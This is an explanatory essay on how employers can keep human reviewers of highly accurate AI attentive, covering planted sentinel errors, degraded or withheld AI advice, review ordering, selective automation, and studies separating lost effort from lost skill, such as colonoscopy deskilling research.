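Copying would be a much bigger problem with highly accurate AI. An officer who earned a bonus for "independent" decisions could copy the AI's recommendation and collect the bonus on 99% of claims. Limiting the bonus to cases where the AI is unsure would help only if the AI's errors were concentrated in those cases.

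### Planting errors on purpose

Copying stops paying if the employer sometimes arranges for the AI's answer to be wrong. Yin and colleagues propose planting sentinel items, which are items with a known error, at random among the ordinary work. The worker earns a bonus for each sentinel she corrects. If the employer makes a share ρ of items sentinels and pays a bonus of b, she checks if

ρ·h·b ≥ c.

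This condition does not depend on the AI's error rate. With sentinels in 2% of the queue, the officer needs a bonus of 5/(0.8 × 0.02) = 312.5 for each sentinel she corrects. Since she finds 80% of them, the insurer pays an average of 5 per item whether the AI errs in 1% of claims or 0.01%. In a month of 500 items, she would see about ten sentinels, correct eight and earn 2,500, just enough to compensate for her effort.

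Theorem 4.1 gives the same result when effort can vary by degree. The worker increases her effort until the expected gain from a slightly higher chance of correcting a sentinel equals the extra strain. In the simplest version of the model, a risk-neutral worker's detection rate equals ρ·b. Because she cannot tell which items are sentinels, she puts the same effort into every item and catches the AI's real errors at the same rate.

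Sentinels differ from the ordinary test questions, with answers known in advance, that companies have long mixed into data-labelling work. The AI attempts an ordinary test question as usual and nearly always gets it right, so a worker who copies the AI also passes. Theorem 3.2 covers pay based on ordinary test questions.

The insurer can pay a smaller bonus if it uses more sentinels. The last column of the table is based on an assumed cost of 100 to prepare each sentinel.

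| Share of sentinels | Bonus for each one corrected | Sentinels in 500 items | Bonus cost per item | Preparation cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 625 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2% | 312.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 125 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 62.5 | 50 | 5 | 10 |

At a rate of 2%, the scheme costs a total of 7 per item. It is worthwhile if a check saves the insurer more than that, which is true whenever the AI's error rate is above about 0.09%.

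An officer could catch every sentinel by rejecting every claim unread, just as she could collect every bounty by flagging everything. This cannot happen in the model of Yin and colleagues, because a worker who leaves the AI's output alone never makes a correct answer wrong, and one who changes it must supply the right answer. For approve-or-reject decisions, the insurer must keep some penalty for wrongly overriding the AI, and the officer's existing penalty of 250 is more than enough.

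The scheme has not had a real test in this research. Yin and colleagues applied it to data from an election survey and a protein study, and report that it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% and 70% respectively. But they calculated the workers' effort from their own model, so these are the savings an employer would get if people responded to bonuses exactly as the model assumes. Participants in the experiment with red and blue balls responded far less to higher rewards than theory predicted, so the officer might need more than 312.5.

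### Can reviewers spot the planted errors?

If the officer could recognise sentinels at a glance, she would correct those and approve the rest unread. Yin and colleagues consider two ways of making them. The employer can alter a correct AI output, which is easy to do at scale but may produce errors that look artificial. It can also reuse real AI errors caught in the past, which have no artificial pattern.

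A very accurate AI makes too few real errors to supply the sentinels. At an error rate of 0.1%, an officer who reads everything finds 0.4 errors a month, but the scheme needs ten sentinels a month for her alone. It would have to show each error to about 25 officers, who might talk to each other. An upgrade can make the collected errors obsolete, because the new AI may make different mistakes. The collection also lacks every error that nobody noticed, so it cannot show whether officers can find the errors that are hardest to spot.

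The officer decides whether to read a claim based on how likely she thinks it is to be a sentinel, given how it looks, so the scheme can work even if the disguise is imperfect. With a bonus of 312.5, she reads a claim if she thinks the probability is at least 2%. Suppose half of the sentinels have an odd layout that she recognises immediately. Only about 1% of the other claims are then sentinels, so the insurer has to raise the bonus to about 620 to keep her reading them. The cost of bonuses more than doubles, to 11 per item, because she also collects the higher bonus on the obvious sentinels.

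It is worse to leave a whole category of claims without sentinels. If the insurer never plants errors in house fire claims, the scheme gives the officer no reason to read them, however large the bonus.

Planted errors must also require the same kind of reading as real ones. If every sentinel contains a wrong date, a sensible officer will compare dates and ignore exclusions. She could then catch nearly every sentinel and still miss most of the AI's real errors. Yin and colleagues point out that a sentinel can be easier to correct than a real error and still work, as long as it is equally hard to find. In proofreading, for example, most of the effort goes into reading closely, and fixing a mistake takes only a moment.

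When the planted error is in an amount of money, its size matters too. A careful officer might dismiss a difference of 10 as unimportant, while anyone would notice a payment 100 times too high. The best sentinels are errors between these sizes, which she would notice only if she compared the amount with the invoices.

### Airport screening and errors that slip through

Airports have long used a similar method, called threat-image projection. As a screener checks X-ray images of luggage, the software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the weapon was fake. The practice shows that an organisation can routinely plant errors in live work even when real threats are extremely rare.

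Airport screening is weaker evidence that sentinels with bonuses would work elsewhere. Airports use projected weapons mainly to measure, train and alert screeners, and a screener who finds more of them does not necessarily find more real weapons. The projected images come from a library, so a screener may recognise a knife they have seen many times. A real smuggler may also hide a weapon in a way the library does not include.

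Airports can also test vigilance more safely than most employers, because a projected weapon was never in the bag and missing it harms nobody. A planted error in an insurance claim could lead to a real payment. If 2% of the items in the queue had planted errors and the officer caught 80% of them, she would approve planted errors in 0.4% of items. At an AI error rate of 0.1%, she would let through real errors in only 0.02% of items, so she would miss 20 times as many planted errors as real ones. If the insurer's software failed to intercept one in 100 of those missed planted errors before payment, they would add an average loss of 0.4 per item to the 2 from real errors. In software or medicine, a planted flaw that reached users or patients could do far more damage.

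The insurer can avoid the danger by building sentinels from claims it has already settled and changing the names and dates. These claims have nothing left to pay by mistake, and the insurer already knows the right answer for each. But an officer who looks up the policy number in another system may find that the claim closed two years ago, so the disguise has to cover every record she might check.

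## Sequencing, withholding and degrading AI advice

Bonuses and planted errors leave the AI's advice on real claims unchanged, but an insurer can also change that advice or when the officer sees it. It could give her a less accurate AI, hide some of the AI's findings, or require her to judge each claim before she sees the AI's answer. It could also use selective automation, in which the AI decides high-confidence claims and the officer reviews only the rest.

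### Making the AI worse on purpose

In the claims example, a worse AI can lead to better decisions. When the AI errs in 1% of 10,000 claims, the officer approves them all unread and 100 errors get through. Suppose the insurer deliberately made just over 150 of the correct recommendations wrong. The AI's error rate would then be slightly above her threshold of 2.5%, so she would read every claim, catch about 200 of the 250 errors and miss 50. The insurer's average loss would fall from 100 to 50 per claim. But the officer would be worse off by 3.75 per claim, and the insurer would have caused 30 of the 50 missed errors. By the same arithmetic, degrading the AI benefits the insurer whenever its true error rate is between 0.5% and 2.5%.

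*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies this possibility in a more general model. It adapts a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever knows enough to decide well.

In the model, a firm and a worker choose among several projects without knowing at first which is which. The firm's favourite is worth B to the firm and βb to the worker. The worker's favourite is worth b to her and αB to the firm. α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the two sides agree more. One project is so bad that picking at random is worse than doing nothing. The AI identifies what the projects are worth with probability E. The worker finds out with probability e, and the effort this takes lowers her payoff by g(e).

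If the AI has the final say, the worker's knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing. She therefore chooses her effort so that

(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. If she has the final say, her knowledge also matters when the AI has found the firm's favourite, because she can then pick her own instead. The left-hand side becomes (1 − Eβ)b, so she works harder. In both cases, she works less as the AI improves.

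With the AI deciding, the firm gets EB + (1 − E)eαB. In the paper's worked example, b is 1 and g(e) is e²/2, so the worker's effort is 1 − E and the firm's payoff is

B × [E + α(1 − E)²].

The table sets B to 1 and α to 0.9. The last column changes b to 0.8, so the worker succeeds only 80% of the time without AI.

| AI's chance of finding the answer (E) | Worker's effort (e) | Firm's payoff | Firm's payoff with a less capable worker |
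|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A firm with the more capable worker does better without AI unless the AI finds the answer at least 89% of the time. With the less capable worker, the threshold is 61%. Whether a mediocre AI is worth using therefore depends largely on how well the worker does without it.

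Athey and colleagues call a system "unreliable AI" if a firm has made it less capable than it could be. In their worked example, the payoff is U-shaped in the AI's capability, so a firm free to choose any level would pick either the best AI available or none. Making a weak AI slightly worse raises the payoff, but removing it raises the payoff more. In the claims example, though, a partly weakened AI can be the best choice because the officer's effort jumps at a threshold instead of changing gradually.

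They also consider an "antagonistic AI", which sometimes recommends a project that the worker particularly dislikes. If she has the final say, she works harder so that she won't have to rely on its advice. An insurer could similarly use an AI whose mistakes lead to angry phone calls to the officer rather than unnoticed overpayments. In the quadratic example, though, such a bias helps only when the firm would do at least as well with no AI.

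According to the working paper, the AI should always have the final say when effort costs are quadratic. The paper's own effort conditions do not support this. If α is 0.9, β is 0.5 and E is 0.5, the firm gets 0.80 when the worker decides and 0.73 when the AI does.

In the model's basic form, the AI either finds the firm's favourite project or finds nothing, so it never gives wrong advice. This is an important limitation in a guide to reviewing accurate AI, because a claims AI that errs in 1% of cases produces wrong recommendations that look just like the right ones.

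### Hiding information to direct attention

An employer could instead keep the AI as accurate as possible and show the reviewer only part of what it finds. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, ask when a well-meaning adviser should withhold information in this way. The adviser wants the person being advised to decide well but, unlike that person, gives no weight to the effort of paying attention. They show that full information is sure to be best only if there is a single issue to learn about. If there are several, hiding some information about one issue can lead the person to pay attention to others.

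If the claims officer only had to learn whether a recommendation is right or wrong, hiding information from her would not help, because that is a single issue. The exception is when each check takes a fixed amount of effort, as in the earlier example of a lump-sum check.

*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), a follow-up by the same economists, works through an example with a teacher and a student. The answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any number between −1 and 1 and scores 4 minus the squared distance from the right answer. The teacher cares only about the score, while the student also cares about the effort of learning, which depends on an attention cost κ.

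Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 0.8. The paper's formulas then give the student an average score of 3.78 if the teacher makes every answer available, and 3.86 if the teacher presents 21% of the true and false answers as uncertain. In the first case, the student learns only whether to lean towards true or false, and he answers two-thirds of the way towards one side each time, even on the uncertain questions. In the second case, he can no longer get a lean on every question. The remaining information is which questions have a definite answer, and he learns all of it.

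The student himself is worse off, because his score rises by 0.08 while the disutility of his effort rises by 0.18. Withholding information generally leaves the recipient worse off, since a person who has all the information can always ignore some of it.

The best policy changes with the attention cost:

| Attention cost (κ) | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Show every answer correctly |
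| 0.5 to 0.86 | Present some true and false answers as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Present all uncertain answers as true, or all as false |
| 1.5 to 2 | Present some uncertain answers as true and the rest as false |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps, because the student will not study |

An adviser who misjudges the attention cost can do harm. If a teacher hid answers on the assumption that κ was 0.8 when it was actually 0.5, the student would score 3.86 instead of learning everything and scoring 4. Few employers could estimate their reviewers' attention costs this precisely, and in the experiments with red and blue balls the estimated cost rose twelvefold as the reward changed.

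*Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, from UCLA Economics, describes a related model whose result is easier to apply. The adviser gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear and full information about medium-stakes cases, which the person then studies more closely. An insurer could tell the officer to pay the obvious claims, without supporting detail, and show her the AI's full analysis of the others.

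### Who judges first

People can still see all of the AI's advice when its order is changed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes AI-first work, in which people see the recommendation and then accept or reject it, from human-first work, in which they make a provisional decision before they see it. According to the studies it cites, people are faster and more confident when the AI goes first, but they are also more prone to anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer they see. Human-first work reduces reliance on wrong advice, but experts who work this way also make less use of AI that is more accurate than they are.

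Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared human-first work with a third arrangement, in which people see the case and the AI's advice together. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment and could then revise it. The researchers treated the majority view of at least ten other radiologists as the right answer.

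| | Image and AI together | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Same, critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| Same, non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Findings on which radiologists usually agree.

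The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. The flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report the finding if they saw the X-rays and the AI's output together, and 11 points more likely if they had diagnosed first. X-rays should hardly differ between 59% and 60% confidence, so the jump is good evidence that the flag influenced their reports. It had little influence on critical findings, perhaps because the radiologists looked more carefully when an animal's life might depend on it.

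Diagnosing first did not take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but times varied so much between radiologists that the study could easily have missed a difference.

The last two rows of the table suggest that human-first work works better with a mediocre AI than with an accurate one. If the estimates are taken at face value, it adds 4 points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and loses 2 when the AI is right, so it is better overall only if the AI errs more than a third of the time. The AI in this study was right about 94% of findings. The one-third figure is only a rough guide, because the differences are small compared with their margins of error and the researchers chose unusually difficult images.

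Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice lowered radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right, because they rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those on which they initially disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including regret. Kirkebøen and colleagues found that people regretted reversing a decision even when doing so improved the outcome.

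Pathologists seem more willing than radiologists to revise their assessments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway from their initial assessment to the AI's, and they gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure. Part of the difference may come from the type of answer, because a pathologist can move a numerical estimate halfway, while a radiologist who becomes a little less sure that a finding is absent may still answer no.

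Earlier experiments with non-experts also had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who decided first relied less on wrong advice, Green and Chen found only marginal gains in accuracy, and a previous study by Fogliato found no difference. Researchers have also tried delaying the AI's answer or showing it only on request. With these measures, known as cognitive forcing, people relied less on the AI and performed better, but took longer.

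Changing the order does not by itself give the claims officer a reason to work. Suppose 10% of claims should be refused and the AI is wrong in 1% of cases. If the insurer penalises only her final decision, she can enter "pay" for every claim, wait for the AI's recommendation and accept it. Reading a claim would still cost her 5 in effort and save her only 2 on average. If the insurer also charged her 250 for each wrong first answer, guessing "pay" would cost her an average of 25 per claim, while reading would cost her 10 in effort and penalties, so she would read. Her wage would have to cover the 5 in penalties, which would be for mistakes the AI might have corrected. The radiologists in the experiment did the work without such penalties, but they knew researchers were watching and the study lasted only 40 images.

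### Selective automation in a fact-checking experiment

Testing every possible way of hiding, rounding or delaying advice would be impractical. The August 2026 version of the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues avoids the need to do so by measuring V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see an AI score of x. The score is the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. The scores are calibrated, so 70% of statements with a score of 70% are true.

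An AI that decided alone would be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule for selective automation follows directly. A statement should go to a person if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x),

and the AI should decide the rest. With a score of 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI could only guess, so people should decide. They did better than the AI at scores between 33% and 69%.

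V(x) also shows whether to hide the scores of the statements that go to people. Hiding means showing one average score for a group of statements with different scores. According to the estimated V(x), people are right 73% of the time when they see a score of 24%, 67% when they see 65%, and 79% when they see 81%. Suppose an employer mixed statements with scores of 24% and 81% so that the average was 65%. People would be right 67% of the time if they saw only the average, and 77% of the time if they saw the real scores. Hiding helps only where the graph of V(x) bends downwards, and the researchers found no significant sign of this.

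The calculation assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the score conveys, regardless of how the AI presents it or which mix of statements it covers. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x) from 1,501 participants and used it to predict how five designs would perform. They then tried all five on 2,000 other people, each of whom judged eight statements under each design. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20.

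| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective automation, scores shown | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Selective automation, scores hidden | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything, scores in three broad bands | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, exact scores shown | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, scores hidden | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

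The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Statements the AI decided by itself count as zero human time. The second design took people less time than the first because the AI decided slightly more of the statements by itself.

Selective automation with the scores shown was the most accurate design, but nearly all of the gain came from the automation. With the scores hidden, selective automation was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than people working without the AI. Showing the scores added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People saw only the statements the AI was unsure about, so the scores gave them little information. The scores mattered much more when people had to judge every statement.

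The predictions were least accurate for people who decided everything without seeing scores. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people.

The researchers also calculated that a computer optimally combining the AI's score with people's own estimates would be right 75.3% of the time, only slightly more often than people and AI under selective automation. In this task, an employer would therefore gain little by collecting people's judgements and feeding them back to the AI.

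People spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 100% than on one with a score of 50%. The effect on what they learned was modest and concentrated among statements the AI rated as probably false. On those statements, lower effort reduced the accuracy of people's own judgement by an estimated 2.7 percentage points.

With a more accurate AI, selective automation sends fewer cases to people, and each human review adds less accuracy. Using the same V(x), Agarwal and colleagues calculate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol would reduce the share of statements sent to people from 45.5% to 13.9%. Selective automation would then be 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o.

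### When hiding advice could still help

Other studies, however, suggest that people sometimes do better with less information from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) in which people did better with a simple yes-or-no recommendation than with the AI's exact probability. There, people had no information that the AI lacked, so persuading them to follow it was bound to help. The 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues found that hiding the AI's assessment improved accuracy in some cases. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters may be another example, but its evidence is weaker.

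The disagreement arises from differences in how sharply effort falls as the AI becomes more confident. The claims officer's effort falls to zero at her threshold, so her V(x) has a step, and hiding information can help.

In the earlier example, the AI errs on 0.4% of the 9,000 routine claims and 6.4% of the 1,000 complicated ones. Under selective automation, the AI decides the routine claims and the officer receives only the complicated ones, whose error rate is high enough that she reads them. The insurer could then add 1,800 unlabelled routine claims to her queue. If she could not tell them from the complicated ones, she would face an error rate of 2.5%, just high enough to make her read all 2,800.

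| Design | Claims she reads | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All claims in one queue, kinds indistinguishable | 0 | 100 |
| AI degraded to just above a 2.5% error rate | 10,000 | 50 |
| Selective automation | 1,000 | 49 |
| Selective automation plus 1,800 unlabelled routine claims | 2,800 | 43 |

Selective automation lets through about as many errors as degrading the AI, but requires a tenth of the reading. It raises the error rate in the reviewer's queue without making any recommendation worse. Labelling the complicated claims would work equally well if she believed the labels. Mixing in routine claims catches about six more errors, but it fails as soon as she learns to recognise a windscreen claim at a glance.

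Selective automation has a drawback here that the fact-checking experiment does not capture. Of the 49 errors that get through, 36 are in routine claims that nobody reads. Reading one of those claims would save the insurer an average of 32 and cost the officer 5, so the insurer would still want them read.

### Is it acceptable to give reviewers worse advice?

By degrading its AI, an employer knowingly causes errors that harm people outside the firm. In the claims example, degrading the AI reduces the errors that get through from 100 to 50, so policyholders as a group are better off. But 30 of those 50 would not have happened if the insurer had left the AI alone. A patient harmed because a hospital deliberately weakened its AI would be unlikely to accept the benefit to the average patient as a justification.

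Withholding correct advice raises a similar problem. In the earlier example of the doctor with three kinds of patient, hiding the AI's result improved the average value of her decisions. But it also left 14% of the severely ill patients untreated, even though the AI had correctly identified all of them.

Secretly degrading the advice raises a separate objection. A reviewer who doesn't know about the tampering cannot judge how far to trust the advice, and she may take the blame for an error her employer planted. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that overseers can understand a high-risk system's capacities and limits, which is hard to reconcile with secretly weakening it.

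One reply is that none of this has to be secret. In the model of Athey and colleagues, the worker knows exactly how capable the AI is and works harder for that reason. Openness protects the reviewer, but not the patient or policyholder. Another reply is that institutions already withhold information for good reasons. Lipnowski and colleagues cite Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), who give examples in which juries make fewer mistakes when judges exclude some evidence. However, courts exclude evidence under public rules, and the parties can argue about what to exclude.

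Deception may also stop working once people learn to allow for it. Participants in the fact-checking experiment relied too heavily on their own information, so a designer might exaggerate the AI's score, for instance by reporting 100% for any statement with a score of at least 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that such a designer would expect 74.7% accuracy, but that once people adjusted, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that honest scores produced.

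The most convincing objection to degrading an AI is that an employer can usually get the same effort from reviewers with less harm. Sentinel items, for example, raise the error rate that reviewers face, and software can remove any that reviewers miss before they do damage. Selective automation is also less harmful, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

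### What each design takes for granted

| Design | Assumption about effort | Assumption about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliable AI | The reviewer works harder when the AI gets worse, and catches more errors than the change adds | She knows, or soon learns, that the AI has got worse |
| Hidden information | She has enough attention for the important issue but would spend it on another | The employer knows her attention cost, and she draws correct conclusions from what she sees |
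| Own judgement first | She does real work before she sees the AI's answer | She will change her mind when the AI is more likely to be right |
| Selective automation | She checks cases when errors are common enough among them | The AI's stated confidence is accurate, and the employer can rely on it |

Selective automation requires the least from the reviewer, because she does not have to trust the AI, revise a judgement or work out what her employer has hidden. However, the AI has to be more reliable when it is confident, since nobody will catch its errors in those cases. An employer can test this reliability by having people read a random sample of the automated cases. It would be much harder to find out what a reviewer believes or how much effort attention takes her.

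## Telling lack of effort from lack of skill

Effort withdrawal and skill loss look alike in a claims officer's results. If e is the share of claims she checks and h is her detection rate, then

share of errors caught = e × h.

Effort withdrawal lowers e and skill loss lowers h. An officer who catches 30% of errors could be checking every claim and detecting 30% of the errors, or checking three claims in eight and detecting 80% of the errors in those, as she always has. Counting more missed errors would not distinguish these cases, because she would miss 70% in both. Statisticians call this an identification problem. To solve it, the insurer has to change something that affects her effort but not her skill.

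### Crossing stakes with AI

Higher stakes give the officer a reason to look harder. Hiding the AI's recommendation also makes her work, because she then has nothing to approve. A single test can vary both. The insurer selects claims that the AI recommended paying, including some sentinel claims that should be refused. It shows the officer the recommendation on half of the claims and hides it on the other half. Within each half, it marks some claims as carrying a large bonus if she refuses a bad one.

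Suppose she caught 80% of bad claims before the AI arrived, and the test gives these invented results:

| Bad claims caught | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes | 30% | 50% |
| High stakes | 60% | 60% |

In her everyday work she catches 30% of errors, down from 80% when she started. With the bonus she catches 60%, so 30 of the 50 points she lost are due to lower effort. The other 20 are due to lost skill, because she misses those errors even when she has every reason to find them.

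The right-hand column tests this reading. With high stakes and no recommendation, the officer is trying hard and nothing is steering her towards approval, so this is the best measure of her remaining skill. The figure is 60%, the same as with the recommendation. If it had been 70%, 10 of the 20 points would have come from anchoring on the AI's answer and only the other 10 from lost skill.

With ordinary stakes and no recommendation, she catches 50%. An insurer that only switched off the AI and compared this figure with the earlier 80% would estimate the skill loss at 30 points instead of 20.

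The two parts can differ from the gains each remedy would produce. On these figures, the officer now checks half of her claims and detects 60% of the errors in them, so she catches 30% of all errors. Paying her to check every claim would raise that share to 60%. Training her back to a detection rate of 80%, without changing her incentives, would raise it only to 40%, since she would still leave half of the claims unchecked. Training adds the full 20 percentage points only if she also checks every claim.

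The natural source for the earlier 80% is the officer's own past scores, but claims may have become harder since then, or the office busier. Colleagues who never used the AI face the same claims today, but they may always have been better or worse than she was. The best comparison uses both and measures how much her score has changed relative to theirs. It is more convincing if the insurer chose at random who got the AI first.

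### Where the inference can fail

The most common mistake would probably be to set the bonus too low, because the reviewer's lack of effort would then look like lost skill. With sentinels in 2% of the queue, the bonus that makes reading worthwhile rises from 312.5 to about 417 if her detection rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, since each reading is less likely to earn her anything. A bonus of 350 would therefore not change her behavior, and the insurer could conclude that she had permanently lost the whole 50 points.

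The insurer can guard against this by raising the bonus in steps and recording how long she spends on each claim. If she takes longer and finds no more errors, she has probably reached the limit of her skill. That limit can be hard to find, since people in the experiments with red and blue balls were still improving at the highest reward on offer.

The insurer also has to count her false alarms, since a large bonus can lead her to refuse more claims of every kind.

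If the officer was also not giving full effort before the AI arrived, her earlier score of 80% understates her skill at the time. If a bonus would have raised that score to 90%, her skill loss would be 30 points rather than 20. Few employers will have tested staff with a bonus before they had any reason to worry.

Reviewers can also relearn during the test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers reviewed AI-written code that contained hidden defects. They found and fixed 28% of the defects in a first round of three tasks and 51% in a second round, after seeing their results from the first. They did more than the required check in about 92% of cases in both rounds, so most of the gain came from better checks. An insurer that always ran the high-stakes claims last would mistake this learning for extra effort. It should randomise the order of the claims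 and withhold results until the end.

Finally, the test needs enough bad claims. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 40 in each condition to tell 30% from 60% reliably, and about 80 to tell 60% from 80%. An officer who sees ten sentinels a month would need eight months to reach 80 in one condition, and her skill might change in that time. In practice the insurer would have to pool results from many officers, so it would learn about the average officer.

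### Missing rare errors while trying to find them

People overlook things that seldom appear, even when finding them is their only task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Wolfe and colleagues first tested this in 2005 by asking people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

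The effect matters for the claims officer because accurate AI makes errors rare. Before the AI arrived, 10% of the claims she reviewed were bad, whereas 1% of the AI's recommendations are wrong. In Wolfe's experiment, rarity alone lowered detection by 23 points, more than the 20 points that the test attributed to lost skill. Searching for a shape on a screen differs from reading a policy, so the figure does not carry over, but it shows that an officer could appear to have lost skill only because bad claims had become rare.

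Reduced effort may explain part of the effect. In the search model, a sensible reviewer stops sooner when an error is less likely, and people who search for rare targets may do the same. If reduced effort were the whole explanation, a large enough reward would remove the effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewards reduced the effect, but rarity influenced people more than reward when the two conflicted.

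Other researchers explain misses by causes other than a choice or a loss of skill. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) argues that people searching moving displays miss rare targets because they need stronger evidence before they react to them, not because they give up too early.

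An insurer can test whether an officer misses bad claims because they are rare or because she has lost skill by adding a condition in which bad claims are as common as they were before the AI. If she catches 80% of them again, she has kept her skill and a refresher course would not help. The insurer should not add many sentinels to the other conditions to get results faster, since making bad claims more common there would make her look better than she is in ordinary work.

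People miss more targets when targets are rare, and this is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also led to more false alarms. Sentinel items should also help a little by making errors more frequent. If the AI errs in 1% of claims, planting errors in another 2% roughly triples how often the officer sees one.

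### Endoscopists who worked without their AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and after that the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the AI was used.

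The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients seen on days when the AI was off in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study compares doctors with their own earlier results and takes the AI away, but it doesn't vary the stakes. It therefore belongs in the top-right cell of the claims table, where lost skill and lost effort both lower the score. The title includes the word "deskilling", but Budzyń and colleagues suggest in their discussion that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it, which mostly describes a loss of effort.

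The timing also fits a lack of effort better than a loss of skill. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much over a short period, so the passage of time could not explain their results. The same argument counts against a large loss of skill within three months.

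An experiment on breast-cancer screening shows that detection can fall without any loss of skill. Mammogram readers detected less when they merely expected support from an AI (Du-Crow and colleagues, 2020, cited by Budzyń and colleagues). Budzyń and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

The researchers in the Polish study had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. That would have been the most direct measure of effort. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

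Something besides the AI seems to have changed. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Earlier trials found an average gain of about eight points from such systems, so doctors who had lost skill but had a good AI to help them should have done better than 25.3%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and calls the result an early signal. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since looked for the same effect and not found it. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

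| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, and suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. Reduced effort would fit this pattern, because doctors who can no longer rely on AI have a strong reason to look carefully again.

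The doctors could also have regained lost skill during the last phase, which gave them months of practice. And the trial cannot rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

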